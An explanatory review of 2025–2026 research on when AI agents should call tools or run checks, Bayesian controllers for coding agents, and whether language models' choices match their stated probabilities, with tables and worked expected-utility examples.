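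ToolGate uses a simple classifier to score each proposed tool call from 0 to 1, and blocks calls that score below 0.5. Ideally, the score would reflect how much running the call, rather than skipping it, changes the chance of a right final answer. But a record of one attempt shows only what happened when the call ran, so ToolGate trains the classifier on a substitute label. This label marks a call as worth making if the call turned a wrong answer into a right one and the final answer was also right.

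That score can overstate the probability that the call will help. In one training set, only 5.5% of the calls counted as worth making, and training gave them extra weight so that both classes mattered equally. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a true probability of about 5.5%, and using it as the threshold for calling treats missing a useful call as 17 times as bad as making a useless one. That ratio reflects how rare useful calls were in the training set, not the cost of a call or the harm from a wrong answer.

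Liu and colleagues tested the gate on five benchmarks with 6,348 questions in total. They measured token use relative to the same agent without the gate.

| Agent | Gate trained on | Accuracy | Token cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Other datasets | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | The same benchmarks | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
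| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Other datasets | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |

The gate cut token use by about a third without lowering average accuracy. The 1.65-point gain in the third row is less convincing because that gate apparently learned from many of the questions used to test it. Its training data include 191 attempts from a benchmark with 191 questions and 1,919 attempts from one with 1,919. For the larger model, training on the same benchmarks lowered accuracy by 1.32 points.

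The gate reduced cost even though its classifiers predicted poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.67 in training. When most calls change nothing, blocking many of them does little damage, even if the choice is crude. A version of the gate whose only input was the tool about to be called reached 72.14% accuracy at 75% of the cost. With the original gate at a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the smaller agent made only 0.31 calls per question, and accuracy was still 71.47%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making fewer calls, and less of it from picking the right ones.

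Asking the agent to judge whether each call was worthwhile more than doubled the number of calls, to 5.88 per question, and reduced accuracy to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly had little effect on cost.

### Training the model to decide

A developer who can retrain the model may not need a separate gate. In reinforcement learning, the model tries several responses to the same prompt, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding correct decisions alone can make a model confident in its mistakes too. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, as ReDAct does, and calculated how much the perplexity distributions for correct and wrong decisions overlapped. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, ordinary reinforcement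 learning increased the overlap from 34.5% to 70.2%.

Their method, TRUST, adds uncertainty to the reward. At each decision the model can answer, call a tool, ask the user for information or say that it cannot help. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + c\,R_{\text{action}}$$

where $R_{\text{action}}$ is 3 for the right action and 1 or 2 for a wrong one. The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on $m$, the average perplexity of the wrong decisions minus that of the right ones:

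$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/0.1}}$$

If wrong decisions have a perplexity of 1.3 and right ones 1.1, $m$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.88, so the right action earns 2.64 from the last term. If the perplexities are reversed, $c$ falls to 0.12 and the same action earns 0.36. The model therefore earns the most when it chooses correctly and is less certain of wrong choices than of right ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on When2Call, a benchmark of the same four-way decision. SAGE, one of the methods they compared, needs no training and uses the value of information to decide whether to ask a question or call a tool.

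| Method with Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy | Unsupported tool calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| SAGE | 73.4% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

TRUST had the highest accuracy and brought the overlap back down to 35.3%, about where it was before training. However, it made more unsupported tool calls than SAGE or ordinary reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues add the two error rates together and report that the total falls from 30.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 22.9% with TRUST. SAGE's total is lower still, at 8.9%. Which method is better depends on whether an unsupported call does more harm than a made-up answer, and the benchmark does not specify how harmful either is.

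The benefits of TRUST training also carried over to longer tasks. On the full BFCL benchmark, the model scored 38.6% before training, 39.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.0% after TRUST. On ToolSandbox, where agents complete conversations that involve several tools, the scores were 52.9%, 39.4% and 56.4%, in the same order. However, on BFCL's conversations with several turns, TRUST scored 49.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 52.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning fell to 22.8%.

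TRUST does not calculate the expected gain of a call. Its reward includes no penalty for using a tool, and a model that answers directly when it should have called a tool still earns two of the three points for its action. Training fixes these values in the model, so a developer whose search provider doubled its prices would have to change the reward and retrain the model. A clear separation in perplexity is also not the same as calibration, so an agent could not use perplexity directly to compare the expected gain of a call with its price.

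## Where to do the calculation: in the model's reasoning or in a separate controller

Once an agent has estimates of the probabilities and costs, it must combine them to choose an action. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) puts the estimates in the prompt and lets the language model choose by reasoning about them. Papamarkou and colleagues propose instead that a separate program, the controller, should maintain the probability estimates and choose the action, while the model only supplies evidence.

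### Reasoning from given probabilities

Ding and colleagues first tried a puzzle with a known best strategy. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check a box first, which multiplies its final reward by a discount $\gamma$. Suppose the probabilities for the three boxes are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and $\gamma$ is 0.2. Committing to the second box has an expected reward of 0.68. Checking it first lowers the expected reward to 0.19, because even a certain win is then worth only 0.2. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, checking first would be better, with an expected reward of 0.87.

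The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 such puzzles.

| Agent | Followed the best strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Program that calculates the best strategy | 100% | 0.649 |
| Model with probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Model with probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Model with reasoning, no probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |

The last row is unsurprising because that model had no way to know which box was most likely. The first two rows compare the two designs on the same numbers, and the reasoning model earned about 4% less than the program. So the arithmetic is not much of an obstacle, at least in a small puzzle. In the escalation tests, fine-tuning on written cost calculations removed nearly all arithmetic errors.

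### Estimating the probabilities for real questions

In a more realistic test, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts from a benchmark called PopQA. It could answer from memory or search first, which multiplied its reward by a $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.65. Searching is the better choice when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{search}} \ge p_{\text{memory}}$$

where the two probabilities are the chances of a right answer with and without a search. To estimate $p_{\text{memory}}$, the researchers asked the model for its confidence and corrected the number with isotonic regression. This method fits success rates from past questions to the stated values, on the condition that a higher stated value never gets a lower rate. The expected calibration error fell from 0.618 to 0.029.

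They used one average $p_{\text{search}}$ for all questions, so the rule amounts to a confidence threshold that changes with the penalty for searching. If search leads to a right answer 58% of the time, the threshold is 0.29 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 0.06 when $\gamma$ is 0.1. Like the need classifiers for tool calls, this rule cannot identify which questions search will fail on.

| Agent | Searches | Accuracy | Reward |
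|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without the estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with the estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The estimates raised the reward by 0.010, which is small enough to be due to chance. A program that ignored the question and searched whenever $\gamma$ exceeded 0.39 would earn about 0.26, so most of either model's reward can be obtained using $\gamma$ alone. The results table doesn't include a program that applies the rule above to the same estimates, which would have shown whether the model's reasoning adds anything.

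### What remains after reinforcement learning

A model might also learn these trade-offs from experience. To test this, Ding and colleagues built a task in which an agent has to read a data file without knowing its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separate the columns. The agent can run a test that reveals one detail of the format, or guess the format and run code based on that guess. Each action multiplies the reward by a discount factor. Hints in the filename, such as "_eu", make some formats more likely, and a very small language model trained on past files used these hints to estimate the probabilities of the formats.

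Suppose one unknown detail has two possible values, the more likely value has a probability of 0.67, and each action multiplies the reward by 0.9. Testing and then running the code yields 0.81. Running the code immediately yields 0.9 if the agent's guess is right and 0.81 if it has to run the code again, or 0.87 on average. If running the code instead reduces the reward by the same factor as four tests, the two plans yield 0.59 and 0.58, so testing first is slightly better.

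Without further training, the estimates raised Qwen3-8B's average reward from 0.229 to 0.240. With reinforcement learning, it earned 0.259 without the estimates and 0.268 with them. Both trained versions learned from the same files, but the one without estimates always tested before running any code, whatever the penalties. The researchers ran reinforcement learning only on this task.

The next table shows how much the trained model with estimates gained over three alternatives. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

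| Cost of running code | Trained model without estimates | Always run code first | Always test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a test | +0.022* | +0.015 | +0.085* |
| One test | +0.012* | +0.006 | +0.051* |
| Two tests | +0.003 | +0.015 | +0.017* |
| Four tests | −0.001 | +0.029* | −0.002 |

After training, the estimates made a clear difference only when the penalty for running code was low. The strategy of always running code first also uses the estimates to guess the format. A program that ran code first at the three lower penalties and tested first at the highest would average about 0.260 and would not be significantly worse than the trained model at any penalty. This comparison slightly favours the program, because its strategy for each penalty was chosen after the results were known.

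Bad estimates can cancel the benefit. The model earned a reward of 0.259 with no estimates, but only 0.251 when Ding and colleagues gave it equal probabilities for every format, and 0.203 when they gave it confidently wrong estimates. They nevertheless conclude that even noisy estimates help.

### A program that holds the belief

The proposal by Papamarkou and colleagues is a position paper with arguments and worked designs but no experiments. Its main example is an assistant that writes code and can consult several checkers before it delivers the result. The controller keeps one probability, the chance that the code will pass its full set of tests, and revises it after each checker's report.

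Suppose that 60% of the assistant's programs pass. This starting belief is the prior. A checker approves 90% of the programs that would pass and 30% of those that would fail. If it approves this one, Bayes' rule gives the new belief, or posterior:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.54}{0.66} = 0.82$$

Now suppose submitting code that passes is worth 100 and submitting code that fails is worth −100. Handing the job to a human programmer is worth 70, because the code will work but take longer. Running a second checker, equally accurate and independent of the first, subtracts 5 from the value of the outcome.

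| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Submit now | 63.6 |
| Hand over now | 70 |
| Consult the second checker, then choose | 77.8 |

Submitting is better than handing over only when the chance of passing is above 0.85. The second checker has a 0.79 probability of approving. If it approves, the estimated chance of passing rises to 0.93 and submitting is worth 86.2. Otherwise the estimate falls to 0.39 and the controller hands over for 70. The expected value of running the check is therefore 82.8, or 77.8 after subtracting its cost of 5. If the check cost 15, the controller would hand over immediately, and this change in behavior would not require retraining a model.

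### Reasons to keep the calculation outside the model

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that language models do not reliably revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They cite tests in which models' predictions lacked properties that Bayesian predictions have, such as staying the same when examples are reordered and the order carries no information. A model could in principle be Bayesian itself, by averaging its predictions over many possible versions of its parameters, but they consider this to require far too much computation for large models.

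The controller's task is much smaller because it needs a belief only about the fact that matters for the decision. A developer can compare that belief with what happened. The system can also store a few probabilities instead of a long conversation history, which saves memory, and someone can check a log of beliefs and actions to see why the system chose as it did.

A separate controller requires the developer to list the possible states and actions and work out how each report relates to the true state. That relation is simple to work out for a checker that only approves or rejects. It is harder for a page of written review, because the developer needs the probability of receiving that review if the code works and if it doesn't. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest learning the relation from past tasks with known outcomes, but they acknowledge that it may stop holding when the tasks change.

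In *Belief-State Engine*, a program applies Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The language model reads the resulting probabilities instead of the raw history and picks the next action. The updates are exact, and the model doesn't have to follow a fixed procedure for choosing actions, but the developer still has to supply the probabilities that the updates use.

### When two reports share a mistake

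The calculation above assumed that the two checkers err independently. Suppose instead that the second checker is the same language model with the same prompt, and always returns the same verdict as the first. Its approval then adds no information, but a controller that treats the two verdicts as independent counts the same evidence twice.

| Approvals | Belief if treated as independent | Correct belief if all repeat the first |
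|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.82 |

After two approvals, the controller calculates an expected utility of 86.2 and submits the code. The true expected utility is still 63.6, so it should have handed over. Real checkers usually fall between full independence and exact repetition. If the second checker repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the correct belief after two approvals is 0.87.

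One remedy is to weaken each report by raising its probability to a power $\alpha$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$\text{new belief} \propto \text{old belief} \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{state})^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, two identical approvals count as one, and the belief is correctly 0.82. But the same setting gives a belief that is too low after a single approval (0.72) and after two independent ones (0.82 instead of 0.93). The right exponent depends on how often the checkers make the same mistake.

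Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting each source's exponent from its past accuracy or tuning it on tasks with known outcomes. Past accuracy alone can't correct for dependence between sources, since two accurate checkers may still miss the same kind of bug. The researchers list better ways to combine dependent reports as an open research problem.

### Uncertainty about what the user wants

The utilities in the example are also guesses, so Papamarkou and colleagues would have the controller treat them as uncertain too. Suppose two independent checkers have approved the code, so the belief is 0.93, and a failed submission is equally likely to be worth −100 or −500 to this user. The average is −300, so submitting is worth 72.4, slightly more than handing over.

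Only this average matters if the controller has to choose at once, but the spread also matters if it can ask the user first. If she says −100, submitting is worth 86.2. If she says −500, submitting is worth only 58.6, so the controller should hand over instead, which is worth 70. Asking therefore leads to 78.1 on average, compared with 72.4 for submitting without asking, so it is worth up to 5.7.

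Learning utilities from behaviour is harder. If the user refuses to let the assistant submit code that it rates as 93% safe, she may consider failures worse than the controller's utilities imply, or she may think this code is more likely to fail than the assistant estimates. Distinguishing the two would require other evidence, such as her own estimate of the risk or her reaction to an actual failure. The position paper does not explain how to collect that evidence.

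### Doing without explicit beliefs

Many agents follow a prompt or a fixed workflow, such as writing code, running the tests and retrying twice. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that this works well for short tasks with low stakes, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities makes such agents perform worse. They expect a controller to be more useful when tasks are long, errors are serious and many tools are available.

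Reinforcement learning can also produce good decisions without a stated belief. The evidence from the file-reading test is mixed. Training raised the reward more than the estimates did, but the model trained without estimates learned one routine and kept using it when the prices changed.

Worst-case methods choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In the code example, submitting could be worth −100 and handing over is always worth 70, so such a controller would hand over every program, even one with a 99.9% chance of passing. This may be right if failure would be a disaster, but for ordinary code it defeats the purpose of the assistant.

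### A controller tested on programming tasks

In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built a controller of this kind and tested it with six language models on nine sets of programming tasks. The controller could check a solution with a syntax checker, a reviewer model or, where available, a few public tests. It could also request a new attempt, run the full set of tests, or give up. A solution earned the reward of 100 only if it passed the full tests. The researchers estimated all the probabilities from earlier attempts and replayed stored attempts, up to three per task, instead of generating new code.

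The largest gains came on SWE-Bench, where models repair bugs in real software projects. A full test cost 90, and the controller beat a policy of testing every attempt by 43 to 75 points per task. But even a correct repair could earn at most 10 after the cost of the test. Claude Haiku 4.5's repairs on one version of the benchmark were correct 21.4% of the time, so a free and perfect checker would have been worth only 2.1. Giving up at once earns 0, which is about 69 points better than testing everything and slightly more than the controller's gain of 67.3.

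Averaged over the twelve SWE-Bench comparisons, the controller gained 63.7 points, and giving up immediately would have gained about 62. The controller's advantage therefore seems to come almost entirely from declining to try, which none of the competing rules could do without losing points on at least one check. Declining is the right decision given those deductions, although it fixes no bugs.

The researchers also varied the prices. The controller did best when a full test cost at least as much as a correct solution was worth. At those prices no evidence can justify the test, so again nothing beats giving up. When the test cost between a tenth of the reward and all of it, running the public tests and continuing only if the code passed often matched or slightly outperformed the controller. When it cost less than a tenth of the reward, testing everything was best.

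A version of the controller that looked only one step ahead scored up to 19.4 points lower than testing everything, even though each full test deducted only 5 points. It assumed that a new attempt was as likely to succeed as any first attempt. On the hardest problem set, first attempts were right about 17% of the time, but revisions of failed ones were right only about 7% of the time, because a failure suggests that the problem is hard. A version that planned three steps ahead using the measured revision rates mostly stayed within 5 points of testing everything.

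The controller's belief was more useful as a confidence score. The researchers measured how well several scores identified wrong solutions to two sets of programming problems, with 1 as the best possible result. The belief averaged 0.87, while the model's token probabilities and the share of checks passed each averaged 0.80. The belief beat the share of checks passed on the hard set but not on the medium one.

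The usefulness of a checker varied widely in these tests. In one combination of task and model, the reviewer model approved correct code more often than faulty code by over 96 percentage points, while in others it approved faulty code slightly more often. A developer would therefore have to measure each checker again for every new model and kind of task. The tests do not settle the problem of shared mistakes, because the controller gave the checkers' reports full weight, as if the checkers were independent.

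Programming suits this approach because the full tests eventually show which attempts were right. *Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (2026) extends it to general language-model services, using a controller that tracks whether a low-compute default response is reliable. These services often have no equivalent of a full test, so the controller must rely on indirect signs of quality.

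## Whether models choose in line with their stated probabilities

A developer who moves decisions into a separate controller usually still asks the language model for some of the probabilities. Calibration tests compare those probabilities with what happened, but they do not show whether the model's own choices depend on them. Suppose the travel assistant states a 0.9 chance that the dates will not change and then buys the refundable ticket. It may be allowing for a very cautious traveller, or the 0.9 may not have affected the purchase. In the second case, the number is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next, and correcting it may not change the assistant's behaviour.

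A pattern of choices can sometimes settle which explanation is right, but a single choice cannot, because nearly any choice is best under some utility function. A model's choices are coherent with its stated probabilities if one utility function could explain all of the choices given those probabilities.

### A pattern that no utility function explains

Three imaginary models each read the records of three patients. For each patient, a model states the probability of illness and then diagnoses illness, diagnoses health or defers to a doctor.

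| Stated probability of illness | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Healthy | Defer | Ill |
| 0.5 | Defer | Ill | Defer |
| 0.8 | Ill | Defer | Healthy |

Each of Model A's choices has the lowest expected loss if a wrong diagnosis is a loss of 1 and deferring is a loss of 0.3.

No utilities can explain Model B. If $p$ is the probability of illness, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

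$$p\,u(a,\text{ill}) + (1-p)\,u(a,\text{healthy})$$

The difference in expected utility between deferring and diagnosing illness is linear in $p$, so its value at 0.5 is the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8. Model B deferred at 0.2 and 0.8, so deferring must have been better than diagnosing illness at both, and therefore also at 0.5, where the model diagnosed illness. These choices contradict each other unless the two actions tie exactly at every probability.

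Model C also passes this test, because a utility function that rewards wrong diagnoses explains all its choices. Coherence is therefore a very weak requirement, since a model can meet it even if everything it does is harmful.

### Testing stated probabilities against medical decisions

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single odd choice may be due to chance. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, allow for this by assuming that an agent adds random noise to each action's expected utility, and that this noise does not depend on the patient. Their tests also allow the agent to distort probabilities systematically, as people often do, so an agent does not fail just for being cautious about risk.

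The study tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. There were 200 cases of each kind, and each was repeated five times. The model gave a probability in one conversation and chose among the three actions in another, so the choice was made without access to the stated probability. The prompts normally included no information about how bad each kind of error would be.

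One test checks whether a model becomes more likely to diagnose illness, relative to health, as its stated probability of illness rises. Fifteen of the 16 combinations of model and condition had no significant violations. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between probability ranges went the wrong way. Choices that involved deferring had violations in eight combinations. In four of those, only a tenth of the comparisons failed, which may be due to chance. GPT-5 at its high setting had no violations of either kind.

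The other test is stricter. Suppose a model states a 0.5 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 of the ill patients and 10 of the others. If its choices depended only on the stated probability and unrelated noise, it would have diagnosed illness at about the same rate in both groups. No utility function can explain the difference, because the stated probability was the same for every patient. The model never saw who was ill, so something in the records must have influenced its choices without affecting the probability it stated.

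To measure this effect, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from the stated probability, then gave it the true diagnosis as well. The table shows how much adding the diagnosis reduced the program's log loss, the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the program gave to the action the model took.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
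| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

A separate statistical test found some dependence in all 16 combinations, and recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove it. But the two measures differ on where the problem is worst. The test found the strongest dependence for Llama on crying infants, where the true diagnosis barely improved the program's predictions.

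A model could fail this test simply because its stated probabilities are noisy. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the stated probabilities varied with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If a model's choices follow a stable estimate and each stated number is that estimate plus noise, the stated number won't fully capture what drives the choice. The results rule out an exact match between the stated probabilities and the ones that guide choices, but many of the gaps are small enough to be consistent with a rough match.

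The researchers also gave the prediction program the patient's details and still found that adding the diagnosis significantly improved its predictions in 12 of 16 combinations. They interpret the improvement as inconsistency that the details do not explain. But the model had only the patient's details, so a program that used them all perfectly would not predict any better with the diagnosis. The improvement probably arose because the program used the details imperfectly or did not receive some of the details in the prompt.

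Stated probabilities also depended on the wording of the question. Telling the model how its answer would be scored changed Llama's average stated probability for a case by about 0.22. It changed GPT-5's at the high setting by about 0.07, which is less than its ordinary variation between runs. In every model, asking for Bayesian reasoning changed the probabilities more than the scoring instructions did. For Llama, a sentence unrelated to the patient could therefore change which action has the highest calculated expected utility.

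Another test used only the models' probabilities. It checked whether a model's beliefs after each possible finding averaged out to its belief beforehand, as they should. The models usually violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those with more coherent choices did not reliably follow it more closely.

### Working backwards from choices to costs

If a model's choices are roughly coherent, a developer can ask what utilities would explain them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer three costs: $c_{FP}$ for diagnosing illness in a healthy patient, $c_{FN}$ for missing an illness and $c_D$ for deferring. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected costs are:

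| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose ill | $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ |
| Diagnose healthy | $p\,c_{FN}$ |
| Defer | $c_D$ |

Suppose a model diagnoses health when its stated probability of illness is below 0.125, defers between 0.125 and 0.5, and diagnoses illness above 0.5. At each switching point, the two neighboring actions have equal expected costs. The upper point therefore implies that a deferral costs half as much as a false alarm, and the lower point implies that it costs 0.125 times as much as a missed illness. Together, these mean the model is acting as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm. Because real choices are noisy, the researchers estimate the costs that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios between these costs are meaningful, because their overall scale is arbitrary, as it is for the utilities that DeLLMa derives from rankings.

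This experiment used the same four models and similar cases. The next table shows how often a program would make the same choice as the model, given a probability and a set of costs. The first column uses the costs the model reported when asked how it weighs errors. The others use costs inferred from its choices. For the last two columns, the decision prompt included either the model's own earlier probability or the true one.

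| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred, own probability in prompt | Inferred, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models described their own trade-offs badly. The trade-offs GPT-5 reported at its minimal setting predicted its choices less often than picking one of the three actions at random would. All four models overstated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with what their choices implied. Asking the models about a specific patient instead of the task in general did not reliably help.

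The inferred costs do better, partly because the researchers fitted them to the same choices. A high score also doesn't require much reasoning about probabilities. A model that always deferred would score 100%, since a deferral cost of zero explains every choice. Some models came close, deferring almost every time in certain kinds of cases when the prompt contained no probability. The inferred ratios are fairly robust to noise in the stated probabilities. When the researchers randomly shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median ratio changed by at most 2.5%.

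Putting GPT-5's own probability in the prompt raised its score at the high setting from 74.6% to 100%. The number changed the model's decisions even though it added no information about the patient. It also raised the inferred penalty for deferring relative to the penalty for errors, so the models made more diagnoses. A developer who adds a probability to a prompt may therefore also change how the model weighs the outcomes.

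The paper shows this by predicting how much each change to the prompt should help. If supplying the true probability corrected only the model's belief, the benefit should be largest where the model's own probability had done the most damage. Instead, the predicted and actual benefits had a weak negative correlation (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the prediction also used the costs inferred from the new choices, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the prediction then depends on the choices whose results it is supposed to predict.

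Telling a model how heavily to weigh each outcome only partly worked. The inferred weight ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some moved too little and others too far. GPT-5's ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so even more often. This happened most often with the weight of a missed illness relative to a false alarm, the trade-off a hospital would probably care about most.

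### Contracts with a known payoff

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion using a simpler decision in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered models a series of nine contracts, each for writing a Python function. A correct solution earned \$1, a wrong one lost \$1, and declining earned nothing. They ran 512 series, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve about half. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and several versions of Claude Sonnet, with hidden reasoning turned off so that they could not solve the task before deciding.

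For each contract, the model wrote its estimated chance of success and its decision in the same reply. For each level of profit so far, the researchers then looked for the probability cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs reproduced nearly all the decisions of every model.

The cut-off also implies a utility for money. At the cut-off $p_T$, accepting and declining are equally good, so if $w$ is the profit so far,

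$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts contracts only when it puts the probability of success above 0.6. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -1.5$, so losing a dollar is 1.5 times as bad as winning one is good. A cut-off of 0.8 would give $u(-1) = -4$. All the models were risk-averse by this measure at every level of profit, although they were told to maximise profit, which calls for a cut-off of 0.5.

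Barkan and colleagues treat these results as evidence that the decisions were approximately rational. One piece of evidence is that every inferred utility function rises with profit, but the formula guarantees this for any cut-offs between 0 and 1. The cut-offs' fit to the decisions is stronger evidence, but a good fit is easy to achieve for a model that accepts nearly every contract. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a cut-off below all of its stated probabilities correctly predicts 95% of its decisions.

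Better calibration would have helped the models much more than better arithmetic. All of them were overconfident, and their average stated chance of success stayed above 0.5 even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the start and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts after a few failures, and its profits rose, although it remained overconfident and had not become better at telling which tasks it could solve.

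This makes the apparent risk aversion hard to interpret. If a model states a probability of 0.8 for contracts it completes half the time, a cut-off of 0.8 maximises profit. Applying the formula to that cut-off would nevertheless imply that the model weights a loss four times as heavily as a gain. Sonnet 3.5 may have been risk-averse, or it may have compensated for stated probabilities that were too high, and its choices alone are not enough to tell which. The prompt's instruction to decline contracts unless confident could also account for some of the caution.

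Working on a task did not generally correct the overconfidence. In another experiment, ten models repairing software bugs estimated their chance of success after each tool call. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An agent that chooses in line with its estimates could therefore continue with a failing task because its estimated chance of success keeps rising.

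### A graded measure of sensitivity

A yes-or-no test treats a model that sometimes slips in the same way as one that chooses at random. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead measures how strongly choices respond to differences in expected utility. The probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha\,EU(b)}}$$

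where the sum runs over the available actions. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If $\alpha$ is 0, every action is equally likely. As $\alpha$ grows, the agent more reliably chooses the best one. With two actions whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, an $\alpha$ of 110 means choosing the better one 90% of the time, and an $\alpha$ of 52 means 74%.

Helzner applied this to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose among gambles on draws from urns, some with partly unknown contents. They made 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The table gives the estimated change in $\alpha$ per unit increase in temperature, with a 90% interval.

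| Model | Insurance claims | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's choices became less sensitive to expected utility as the temperature rose. On the gambles, $\alpha$ fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. The results for Claude are inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 36 per unit or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), an earlier report on the same experiments, notes that the researcher ran two of the four combinations only after the first two gave different results, so the comparison between models is exploratory.

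These experiments do not test stated probabilities, because the analysis estimated the models' beliefs, utilities and $\alpha$ together from their choices. The models wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, and another program turned the text into 32 numbers. Each task had only 30 items, so with 32 numbers per item the estimated beliefs could follow almost any pattern, limited mainly by the prior assumptions of the analysis. A high $\alpha$ here shows that the model preferred much the same items from one menu to the next, not that it would choose in line with a probability it wrote down. Helzner notes that the choices reveal little about the beliefs and utilities separately, and does not use $\alpha$ to rank the models by rationality.

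### Why the studies reach different verdicts

Whether a model appears to choose in line with its stated probabilities depends heavily on the test. On the same medical choices, GPT-5 at the high setting passed every check that diagnoses become more frequent as the stated probability rises, but failed every check of a stricter requirement, that its choices contain no information about the illness beyond what the stated probability provides. The contract study tested for something of intermediate strictness, a single cut-off for each level of profit. It did not apply the stricter check, which its models might also have failed.

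How the researchers obtained the probabilities matters about as much. The contract models wrote their probabilities immediately before deciding, so the numbers were in the text when they chose, whereas the medical models usually chose without seeing theirs. When Yamin and colleagues put the number in the prompt, all four models became more consistent, which suggests that the contract results would have looked less rational if the models had stated their probabilities in a separate conversation. Developers can build agents either way, so they should test the arrangement their agent will use.

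The tasks also differ. A contract has two options and a stated payoff. The diagnosis prompts added a third option, deferral, and left the models to decide how bad each error was. Deferral caused most of the violations in the medical tests. A model that weighs errors differently for different patients, perhaps because some are younger, could look incoherent when the analysis assumes the same weights for every patient.

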